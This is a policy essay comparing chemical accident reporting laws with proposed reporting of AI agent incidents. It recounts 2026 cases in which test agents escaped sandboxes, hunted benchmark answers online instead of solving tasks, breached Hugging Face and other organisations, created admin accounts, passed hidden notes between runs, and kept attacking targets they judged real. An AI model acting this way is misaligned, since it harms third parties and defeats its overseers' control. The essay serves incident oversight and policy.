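# Mandatory Incident and Near-Miss Reporting for AI Agents: What Chemical Accident Reporting Teaches

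## What chemical accident reporting is for, and what an AI agent incident is

Chemical accident reporting laws require companies that handle dangerous substances to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong at their plants. European countries have shared such rules since the 1980s, and the United States introduced its own after 1990. Lawmakers writing these rules have to decide who reports, which events they report, how quickly, and what the authority may do with the information. They now face the same questions about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites. In 2026, some of these agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and most of those events fell below or near the threshold for mandatory reporting. The chemical industry has about forty years of experience with reporting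 laws, but how much of it helps with AI depends on why each rule worked.

### From Seveso and Bhopal to the reporting laws

On 10 July 1976, a reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA chemical plant in Meda, northern Italy, and sent a cloud containing dioxin, an extremely toxic by-product, over the neighbouring town of Seveso. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) partly blames faster production and poor management of procedures. The release killed nobody immediately. *Major Accident Prevention Policy in the European Union* (Duffield, 2003) reports that it contaminated about 25 square kilometres, that more than 600 people had to leave their homes, and that as many as 2,000 were treated for dioxin poisoning. In 1974, an explosion at Flixborough in England had killed 28 people.

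The European Community responded with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), which soon became known as the Seveso Directive. A directive is a European law that requires each member state to achieve a set result through its own legislation. Under this one, a plant's operator had to inform the national authority immediately after a major accident, then report the circumstances, the substances involved, the data on harmful effects and the emergency measures as these became available. National governments in turn had to inform the European Commission, which had to keep a register of major accidents, their causes and the experience gained, for member states to use in prevention.

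That register is now eMARS, the EU database of major chemical accidents and near misses. It grew slowly. CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS* gives a total of 178 accidents for 1984 to 1993. The Commission's research centre ran it until the end of 2025, and another EU body took over in January 2026, according to the European Environment Agency's *About the Industrial Safety site*. The directive is in its third version and covers about 11,000 sites.

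The American rules followed a worse disaster. In 1984 water got into a tank holding 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, and the resulting toxic cloud killed more than 2,500 people and injured over 200,000, by Duffield's figures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, then looked at American plants that made or used the same chemical and found a gap in its own rules. Its standards dealt mostly with routine, daily exposure and did not cover the precautions that prevent a large sudden release, according to the preamble to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The gap became harder to ignore in August 1985, when a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people.

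In November 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The amendments led to the OSHA rule just mentioned, the Process Safety Management standard, which requires employers to manage the hazards of processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Congress specified that the standard must require employers to investigate every incident that caused, or could have caused, a major accident in the workplace. A second regime, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, requires sites that use extremely hazardous substances to file a risk management plan and resubmit it every five years, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page. In February 2026, the agency proposed to loosen these requirements.

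The amendments also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, which investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot fine anyone. The CSB says it did not start work until January 1998.

### Incidents, accidents and near misses

An incident is an event that caused harm or could have. Wei and Heim (2025) use the word this way in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and distinguish it from a hazard, which is a standing condition. For example, a corroded pipe is a hazard, and the pipe bursting is an incident.

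In ordinary speech an accident is an incident that did harm. European law draws the line a little differently for a major accident, which the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) defines as an occurrence such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at a covered site and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. Danger is enough. A large cloud of chlorine that drifts across a housing estate while everyone happens to be away could still fit the definition. (Separate criteria decide which of these accidents a government must report to the Commission.)

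A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. The label is looser in the eMARS database, where a near miss on an EU site is an event that does not qualify as a major accident. A count of near misses from eMARS may therefore include smaller accidents that did real damage.

The operator is whoever runs the hazardous activity. The 2012 directive defines the operator as the person or company that operates or controls the site or, where national law provides for it, has decisive power over the site's technical operation.

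### Four jobs for one report

A report can do four different jobs, and most arguments about reporting rules turn out to be arguments about which of them matters most.

An accident report can alert the people who have to respond. A fire crew needs to know which gas is in the air, and a hospital needs to know what its patients have breathed in. A rough report within the hour is more useful here than a complete one a month later.

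It can also teach other operators, which is the stated purpose of eMARS. This takes far longer because the lesson depends on an investigation. The European Commission says on the database's website that a report takes about three years to complete on average, and longer if there is substantial legal activity around the accident.

Governments also use accident reports to track whether accidents are becoming rarer, which requires counting every event above a fixed threshold in the same way each year. The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) treats the number of major accidents as a key indicator of the directive's success. It reports 62 major accidents and 24 near misses across some 11,000 sites from 2019 to 2022, and cites these figures as evidence that the directive helps keep accidents infrequent.

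The Commission's published accident data may serve well enough for teaching, but they are weak evidence of how many accidents occur. Major accidents appear to fall from 24 in 2021 to 6 in 2022, but the Commission notes that the data are partial because many cases are still under investigation. It also reports an average of 22 major accidents a year for the period, which matches all 87 published events, including near misses, divided by four. The 62 major accidents alone would average between 15 and 16 a year.

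Finally, a report can support enforcement. Under the 2012 directive, the national authority must make sure the operator takes the necessary remedial measures after a major accident, and member states must close a site whose precautions are seriously deficient. They must also set penalties for breaking the rules.

These jobs interfere with each other. If the agency that writes and enforces the safety rules also receives every accident report and investigates the accidents, it hears of violations quickly and can act on them. This arrangement helps enforcement but is bad for teaching. According to the committee report in the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, an agency that made the rules is unlikely to be quick to admit that they were insufficient, and its investigators tend to look for violations, almost to the exclusion of causes that nobody can be penalised for.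 But when a plant that complied with every rule blows up, the cause that other plants most need to hear about is one that no rule covers. Congress therefore kept the CSB separate from both OSHA and the EPA.

In 2010, a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in Belle, West Virginia. The board traced it to a lack of planning, poor communication between plant operators and deferred maintenance, the kind of causes the senators had in mind. Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, draws the same contrast in The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (June 2026). He says OSHA and the EPA mainly establish whether a company broke existing regulations, while the CSB investigates why the disaster happened. The White House disagrees and has proposed ending the board's funding, arguing that it duplicates the other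 two agencies' work.

All of this is argument and testimony from people who know the system, and nobody in the debate offers data comparing the two kinds of investigation. Wei and Heim reach a similar view after reviewing nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare but not chemical plants. They conclude that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs, and that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems.

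### When a report is useful

A report is useful if someone outside the reporting site changes something because of it. A hospital might prepare for a particular poison, a rival company might redesign a valve, or a legislature might rewrite a rule, so any of the four jobs can meet this standard. A report that only leads its own plant to replace a pipe does not meet it, because the plant could have done that without telling anybody.

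The European register passed this test at least once. Duffield writes that the accident reports governments sent in showed that most of the accidents had root causes in deficient management. The second Seveso Directive, adopted in 1996, therefore required operators to draw up an accident prevention policy and, at sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances, to carry it out through a safety management system. A single plant's report could hardly have justified these duties, which also applied to companies that had never had a major accident.

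The measure favours changes that leave a trace in law or in official recommendations. It misses, for example, an engineer in Spain who reads about a fire in France and quietly moves a storage tank, so any tally of useful reports is likely to be too low. It is easier, though, to overcount by treating reports received or recommendations issued as changes. The CSB has made more than 1,000 recommendations, according to The Vindicator, but the relevant figure here is the share that companies, trade associations and regulators adopted.

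### What an AI agent does, and why it can cause an incident before release

A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out commands in the model's output, such as instructions to run code or open a web page. The program returns each result to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop can run for hundreds of steps without a person approving each one. For example, an agent fixing a software bug might read the files, edit them, run a test that fails, download a missing component and try again.

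How much damage the agent can do depends mostly on which accounts, passwords and network connections it can access. The limits on that access are its containment, as vessels and pipes are for a chemical. A common form is a sandbox, a computing environment from which the agent is supposed to have no route to anyone else's machines. Even the download in the example requires the sandbox to allow an outside connection.

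All of this can happen before a product launch. The developer, the company that trains the model, also runs it as an agent during training, tests what it can do, and often lets its own staff work with it for weeks or months before customers see it. Some of the tests ask the agent to break into a practice system, to find out whether it could break into a real one. The agent's commands in these tests are real, so if the sandbox has a gap or somebody has left it connected to the internet, they can reach strangers' computers. In 2026, one of the organisations breached was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

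This problem rarely arises in chemical law, because duties under the Seveso Directive depend on the quantity of dangerous substances present at a site, whether or not the operator has sold any of the product. Discussions of AI incidents have tended to start from products in use. Wei and Heim, for instance, class incident reporting as a post-deployment measure, and their opening examples include a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code. A reporting scheme designed around products in use could miss an agent that causes harm during testing.

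With AI, the company that builds a hazardous system is often not the company that runs it, so two more terms are necessary. A deployer is a company that uses a model in its own work or in a service for customers. The operator of an agent is whichever company is running it at the time. During a test before release, the developer is normally the operator and holds all the records. When a bank runs an agent on another company's model, the bank is the operator and can see what the agent did to its systems, but only the developer can retrain the model.

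An AI agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused or could have caused harm, whether or not the model was on the market. A gap in a sandbox that no agent has yet used is a hazard. If an agent gets through the gap and reaches another company's server, but the stolen password it tries there has expired, that is a near miss. If the password works and the agent copies customer records, harm has occurred.

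### The test for carrying a rule over

Shared vocabulary makes chemical plants and AI agents sound more alike than they are. Both are described as having "containment", for example, but gas escapes through existing holes, while an agent that finds one route closed may try another. Resemblance is therefore not enough to justify copying a rule without first identifying the condition that made it work at chemical plants and checking whether that condition holds for AI agents.

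The duty to report an accident immediately works at a chemical plant largely because the operator can hardly fail to notice a major accident. There is a fire, an alarm sounds, or people start to cough. An AI agent's intrusion into another company's server may leave only a few lines in a very long log, and the operator finds out when somebody reads them. An immediate deadline by itself would therefore achieve little. A law could try to fix this by also requiring operators to monitor their agents and keep the logs, a second rule that chemical accident reporting doesn't need.

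## AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they became known

In most of the AI agent incidents that became public in 2026, the operator took weeks or months to notice what its agent had done. A legal reporting deadline that starts when the operator becomes aware of an event can't shorten that delay, only the time between noticing the event and reporting it. The order of the disclosures also matters, because one company's announcement could prompt another to check its own logs.

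### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself detected a break-in to part of its production systems, the ones that serve real users. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys), but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that staff used AI to reconstruct the attack and had to switch models partway through because the safety guardrails on the leading ones blocked the analysis.

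OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. On 17 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff who investigated the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the agents were its own, and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore learned the source of the break-in nine days after it began on 11 July.

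Separate actions by agents against OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert of 19 July, which was unrelated to Hugging Face. Without those actions, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

OpenAI had been running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some of its products' safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents looked for the answers online instead of solving the exercises, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find them. They reached the internet on 8 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned datasets and credentials but gave much less detail, and OpenAI's logs helped fill in the rest.

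Most of the agents' activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in many separate test runs and left notes for one another on an internal server. During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that had carried such notes and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

OpenAI had also received several warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced this to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the internal server offline, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server down, fixed the weaknesses they had found,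 and let the security tests resume on 7 July, but the agents got out again a day later.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the note-passing or appreciate its significance in early July. The June and early July events were near misses for the outside world, and people inside the company had seen parts of them at the time.

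### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found break-ins at three real organisations, the earliest in April. The break-ins occurred in six runs, about one in 23,500.

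All six runs were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. They took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

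The most serious harm occurred because the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It concluded in all four runs that the target was real, but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software. The code stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the agent then used. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

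Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so they might never have found out without the search.

A larger search later turned up a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four arose in tests built by the same outside partner. In July, within a week of discovering the incidents, Anthropic judged them to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In a later assessment, it called the actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked.

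Google's case came out of the same tests. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the relevant developers in late July and that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had first reported them. Google says it contacted the affected companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from them, and Sabin writes that the model stopped once it was clear that the companies were real.

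Google therefore knew about the hacks for about seven weeks before the public did. It had judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anthropic published within a week of finding similar events in tests by the same company.

Semafor reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular objects to counting all of these as separate incidents. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same underlying issue that Anthropic had described on 30 July, and says that several customers' models had targeted the same real domain. This makes the totals hard to interpret. If three developers each report a break-in at one small company, a register could correctly record three incidents, one victim or one faulty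 test.

Irregular also explains why nobody noticed the break-ins sooner. They happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Attacking is the task in a hacking test, so the logs are full of attacks, and a tool that flags suspicious behaviour flags nearly everything. These few runs were different because the target was real, which a log entry may not show.

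An agent can also cause an incident inside the environment its operator intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, according to ComplexDiscovery. In the most serious episode, an agent running on Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to influence the volunteers and developers who maintain real open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute found no harm from them.

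### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it, hundreds of them malicious. The RubyGems team noticed at once, closed the site to new users for four days and removed more than 500 packages. A member of its security team publicly called the event a major malicious attack. Security companies could not work out the purpose of the attack, because the packages were collecting public documents from British local government websites.

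Four months later, three outside researchers argued that the packages came from OpenAI's agents, which were apparently carrying out web research tasks (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classed the ones the researchers tested as AI-written. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers do not know whether the attempts succeeded. By their timeline, the activity began on 5 May and agents were still uploading packages on 18 June.

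The researchers worked only from public packages and conversations with the affected sites, without access to OpenAI's records. A name containing "oai" is weak evidence by itself because anyone can type it. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, is more persuaded by the resemblance to an earlier incident, in which agents had used abandoned public wikis for similar research, using similar tricks. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Together, this evidence makes OpenAI the likely source, but it is not proof of the kind that matching credentials provided in the Hugging Face case.

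According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found the attack and had not disclosed it. A law would need a different remedy for each.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI research model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. It used a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anyone can download figures from the site anonymously, but the model also got into areas that the government says were not public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 June and that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September,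 84 days later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on 24 September, calling it a hack. He also questioned the delay and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

The two sides agree that there is no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's personal records, but they differ on what else it did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model saw aggregate figures and the names of some internal files, while Albanese alleges that it also saved files of its own on a government server. That allegation was still under investigation in late September. The disagreement matters for classifying the event because writing to a government server is more serious than reading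 file names. After three months, a quick look at the server might no longer settle the question.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

In October Anthropic disclosed further incidents, some of them on US federal, state and local government websites. The models' actions included exploiting basic software flaws, getting around restrictions on public data, and submitting forms they should not have, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House, and it withheld some names at the request of the affected organisations. It rated the incidents as less severe than its earlier ones.

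Claude models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. The agents went to the real site after practice environments failed to load, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one application dates from May and the other 19 from August, and that the department had processed none of them when the error came to light.

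In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching a description in the area. It sent the tip in July, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026). The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The August visa applications came after Anthropic had searched its logs, published the results and promised closer monitoring. But Anthropic had chosen where to look based on the Hugging Face breach, so that first search covered cybersecurity tests, not ordinary office tasks such as filling in a visa form.

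### How the cases came to light

The table gives the dates when each affected organisation and the public learned whose agent was responsible. Each delay starts at the first known harmful action.

| Case | When it happened | Who first noticed | When the affected organisation learned the source | When the public learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching old logs in July | 27 July, for the two it could reach (up to about four months) | 30 July |
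| RubyGems | 5 May to 18 June | RubyGems, by 12 May | Around 11 September, from outside researchers (four months) | 11 September |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Late July at the earliest (about two months or more) | 18 September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI | 10 September (84 days) | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July (nine days) | 21 July |
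| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | By early October (up to about five months) | October |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic | After about two months | October |

Hugging Face learned the source of its attack faster than any other victim, and it was the only victim that investigated at the same time as the operator. RubyGems noticed its attack just as quickly but had nobody to compare findings with. Victims have records of what happened to their systems and operators have records of what their agents did, but it usually takes both to trace an attack to an agent. In Irregular's tests, a third company held some of the logs, whereas developers are usually assumed to run their own tests and hold all the records.

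Most of these incidents arose in tests or other internal work, partly because developers switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the conduct it found in July. OpenAI reports that in a later test, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the standard ChatGPT set-up. But the companies searched test logs, and incidents among customers, who run agents on their own systems and keep their own records, would be harder for a developer to find. Testing therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the known incidents than of all incidents.

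The measured harm was small. The worst confirmed losses were private code and credentials at Hugging Face, a few hundred rows of one company's data, and four days without new users at RubyGems. The actual harm may have been greater, because nobody has established whether the agents obtained RubyGems users' keys, and the victims in Anthropic's July cases had not known they were affected.

Much of what is public can be traced to Hugging Face's detection of one intrusion. Its notice of 16 July helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching two days later. Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which notified the other developers within days. OpenAI's announcement thus prompted other companies to act far sooner than a typical entry in the European register of chemical accidents could. Because discovery depended largely on this chain, the known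 cases are a minimum. A company that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or it may not have searched its logs.

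## Which chemical accidents must be reported

Google judged for itself that the break-ins by its Gemini model did not require public disclosure. Chemical reporting laws leave operators less room for such judgments because they define in advance which events must be reported. The condition that makes an event reportable is called the reporting threshold.

Most reporting thresholds for chemical accidents are based on either the amount of a substance that escaped or burned, or the effects on people, property or the environment. A threshold based on quantity can apply to a leak that hurts nobody. One based on effects applies only after some harm or disruption, but it covers any substance, including those regulators haven't listed.

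### The European criteria

European law uses both kinds of criteria. Annex VI of the Seveso Directive lists them, and a national government must notify the European Commission of any major accident that meets at least one. An operator's duty to tell its own national authority depends instead on the directive's definition of a major accident, which requires "serious danger" and contains no numbers.

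The quantity criterion uses a list of dangerous substances in Annex I, which gives two amounts for most substances. A site that holds the smaller amount is a lower-tier site under the directive, and one that holds the larger amount is an upper-tier site with stricter duties. A fire, explosion or accidental discharge meets the criterion if it involves at least 5% of the upper-tier amount. For chlorine, the two amounts are 10 and 25 tonnes, so a leak of 1.25 tonnes or more qualifies even if it causes no harm. A smaller leak qualifies only if it meets another criterion.

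The same percentage produces very different limits because the quantities on the list already reflect how dangerous each substance is. The limit is 1,250 tonnes for petrol, 10 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas, 7.5 kilograms for methyl isocyanate and 50 grams for dioxins. Methyl isocyanate is the chemical that escaped at Bhopal, where the tank held more than 5,000 times the limit.

The remaining criteria concern consequences. An accident must be reported if it kills anyone, puts at least six people on the site or one person outside it in hospital for at least 24 hours, or leaves a home outside the site unusable. The annex gives no reason for the different injury thresholds, though an injury outside the site does show that the hazard spread beyond it.

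The European Union measures disruption by multiplying the number of people affected by the number of hours. An accident must be reported if people are evacuated or ordered to stay indoors for more than two hours and the product is at least 500. Evacuating 100 people for five hours just meets this threshold. Ordering 10,000 people to stay indoors for 90 minutes does not, even though the product is 15,000, because the order lasts less than two hours. The same rule applies to the loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service, except that the product must be at least 1,000.

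An accident must also be reported if it causes long-term damage to at least half a hectare of protected habitat, or damage to at least 10 hectares of ordinary land, 10 kilometres of river or one hectare of lake. The same applies if it causes at least €2 million of property damage on the site or €500,000 outside it. A major accident that directly involves a dangerous substance and has effects in another country must be reported whatever its size. Under Annex VI, governments should also report near misses and smaller accidents that they consider technically interesting.

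These reporting rules apply only to sites that the directive covers. A plant that holds nine tonnes of chlorine and nothing else on the list is below the lower tier. It could lose the whole stock, about seven times the 1.25-tonne limit, without triggering any duty under the directive. An addition rule narrows this gap for sites with several listed substances. For example, a site with six tonnes of chlorine (60% of the lower-tier amount) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (50%) is covered because the percentages add up to 110%.

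### The American rules

*Reporting an accidental release* (2023), the CSB's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the owner or operator of a fixed site to report any accidental release that results in a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The rule applies to any quantity and has no list of substances. Substantial damage means at least $1 million, on or off the site. A serious injury is one that leads to death or formal hospital admission, so a single admitted worker is enough to require a report.

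The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), which introduced the rule, explains why the board left out quantities. Several companies and trade groups had argued that the board could rely on the National Response Center, a federal call centre that already takes about 30,000 reports a year under various laws. The board's own records for January 2009 to July 2019 listed 1,923 accidents that killed somebody or put somebody in hospital, but it could find matching call-centre reports for only 253 of them, or 13%. Even for those, it had usually heard from the news media first.

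One explanation is that some of the laws requiring reports to the call centre apply only above a certain quantity, and a smaller release can still kill. The board adds that other factors may have contributed, so the missing 87% can't be attributed entirely to quantity thresholds. Some companies may not have called. The board's list also came largely from first-day news coverage, so it probably lacks accidents that journalists never heard about.

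The argument against lists of substances is stronger, because it doesn't depend on these figures. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, noted that the OSHA and EPA lists leave out most reactive substances, which are dangerous because of how they react or decompose. Neither list includes ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser ingredient that exploded at West, Texas, in 2013 and killed 14 people by the federation's count. Part of the CSB's job is to recommend additions to such lists. If companies reported only accidents with listed substances, the board would learn least about the hazards that regulators had overlooked. It therefore defined an extremely hazardous substance by the harm it can cause, alone or in combination with others. Some companies worried that this definition was too vague to apply, but the board replied that after a death or a hospital admission there is rarely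 much doubt that a substance qualifies.

The accidents in the board's records were also spread across the economy. Those with an industry code fell into 441 industries. Oil refineries had the most, with 54 accidents, less than 3% of the total. Poultry processors had 13, and fitness and sports centres had 10. Rules written for large chemical plants would miss many of these sites.

In 1990 Congress told the board to write a reporting rule, but the board did not open until 1998. A government inspector general recommended the rule in 2004, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, did the same in 2008. In 2009 the board published four possible approaches and received 27 comments, then took no further action for almost ten years. In February 2019 a federal judge, ruling in a case brought by Air Alliance Houston and others, ordered the board to finish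 within 12 months. The board published the final rule in February 2020.

The board could probably wait because news searches and the call centre's reports were enough for it to choose the few accidents it had the staff to investigate. Industry groups still called the rule unnecessary in 2020, and the board's first answer was that the statute and the court required it.

The number of reports depended heavily on which injuries counted. The board forecast about 200 reports a year, based on past accidents that led to a death or a hospital stay. But its draft rule also counted some injuries that did not lead to a hospital stay, and commenters predicted thousands of reports a year. The American Forest and Paper Association based its estimate on 17,000 cases in which a worker missed at least a day of work after exposure to a harmful substance. The board thought this greatly exaggerated, because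 nobody knew how many of those exposures came from accidental releases, but it still removed the injuries that did not lead to a hospital stay. It estimated that each report would take 15 minutes and that the 200 reports would cost all companies together $1,860 a year.

The definition of "ambient air" mattered almost as much. The statute covers releases into ambient air, and several commenters wanted the board to use an EPA definition that covers only outdoor air that the public can access. That would have excluded accidents that gassed workers inside a building. The board refused and defined the term to include air inside the site.

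The EPA also bases reporting on consequences, but only for certain processes. Companies under its Risk Management Program must include in their plans a five-year history of accidental releases that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm off site, including evacuations and environmental damage. The history covers only releases from a "covered process", which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines as one with more than a threshold quantity of a regulated substance. Ammonium nitrate is not a regulated substance, so an explosion of it alone would not appear in the history, even if it killed people.

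### The industry standard

The lowest quantity thresholds come from a voluntary industry standard, Recommended Practice 754. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel and the CSB both recommended common measures of safety performance. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, created the standard in response. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) explains how companies apply it.

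The standard counts losses of primary containment, meaning any unplanned or uncontrolled release from the tank, pipe or other equipment meant to hold the material. A release counts even if a second barrier, such as a wall around the tank, catches all of it. The more serious events form Tier 1. For chlorine and other toxic gases in its class, the Tier 1 threshold is 25 kilograms outdoors within any one hour, a fiftieth of the Annex VI figure. Indoors the threshold is 2.5 kilograms, because people in an enclosed space are closer to the gas and find it harder to leave. Tier 2 covers smaller releases, starting at 2.5 kilograms of chlorine outdoors.

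The one-hour rule separates sudden failures from slow leaks. A pipe that leaks 20 kilograms of chlorine an hour for a whole day loses 480 kilograms without reaching the Tier 1 quantity in any one hour. Often nobody knows how long a leak lasted, such as when a worker finds a drain valve that was left open overnight. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), a companion guide from an engineering body, tells companies to assume one hour in such cases. The whole loss then counts toward the threshold, so not knowing the duration doesn't help a company avoid reporting.

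This low threshold puts minor leaks in the same tier as disasters, so the standard gives each Tier 1 event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points for each of five kinds of consequence. A release just above the limit scores one point for quantity, while one that kills a member of the public scores 27 for harm to people. A chlorine leak large enough to qualify under Annex VI would score 27 points for quantity if the chlorine escaped within an hour.

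Companies and their trade bodies can also change these thresholds. In 2021 they removed outdoor spills of strong acids and bases from Tier 1, arguing that such spills had tended to do less damage than toxic or flammable releases. CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount spilled. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, reports that another revision raised the Tier 1 limit for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000. Comparing years before and after such a change requires recounting the older events under the newer rule.

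The table sets the main thresholds side by side.

| Scheme | Sites covered | Quantity released | Harm to people | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso Annex VI | Sites above the directive's listed amounts | 5% of the upper-tier amount (chlorine: 1.25 tonnes) | One death; 24 hours in hospital for six people on site or one outside | €2 million on site or €500,000 outside |
| CSB rule | Any fixed site | No threshold | One death or hospital admission | $1 million |
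| EPA accident history | Processes above a threshold quantity of a listed substance | No threshold | Deaths and injuries; evacuation outside the site | Significant damage on site; known damage outside |
| API Tier 1 | Mainly refineries and petrochemical plants that take part | Set amount within one hour (chlorine: 25 kg outdoors) | A worker's death or lost workday; an outsider's death or hospital admission; an official evacuation | $100,000 from fire or explosion |

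The choice of criteria affects which leaks get reported. If two tonnes of chlorine escape from a large plant within an hour and drift over empty fields, the leak meets Annex VI but not the CSB rule. The reverse is true if 100 kilograms escape and one worker spends two nights in hospital. Both leaks meet API Tier 1.

### How many accidents the European criteria bring in

The Seveso Directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022. The European Commission counts 62 major accidents from 2019 to 2022, which is 15.5 a year, or about one a year for every 700 sites. The Commission's own average of 22 a year is consistent with its data only if it includes all 87 published events, including near misses.

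Late publication makes both averages too low. It almost certainly explains why only 6 of the 62 accidents date from 2022. Without 2022, the average for major accidents rises to 18.7 a year, and later reports may raise it further.

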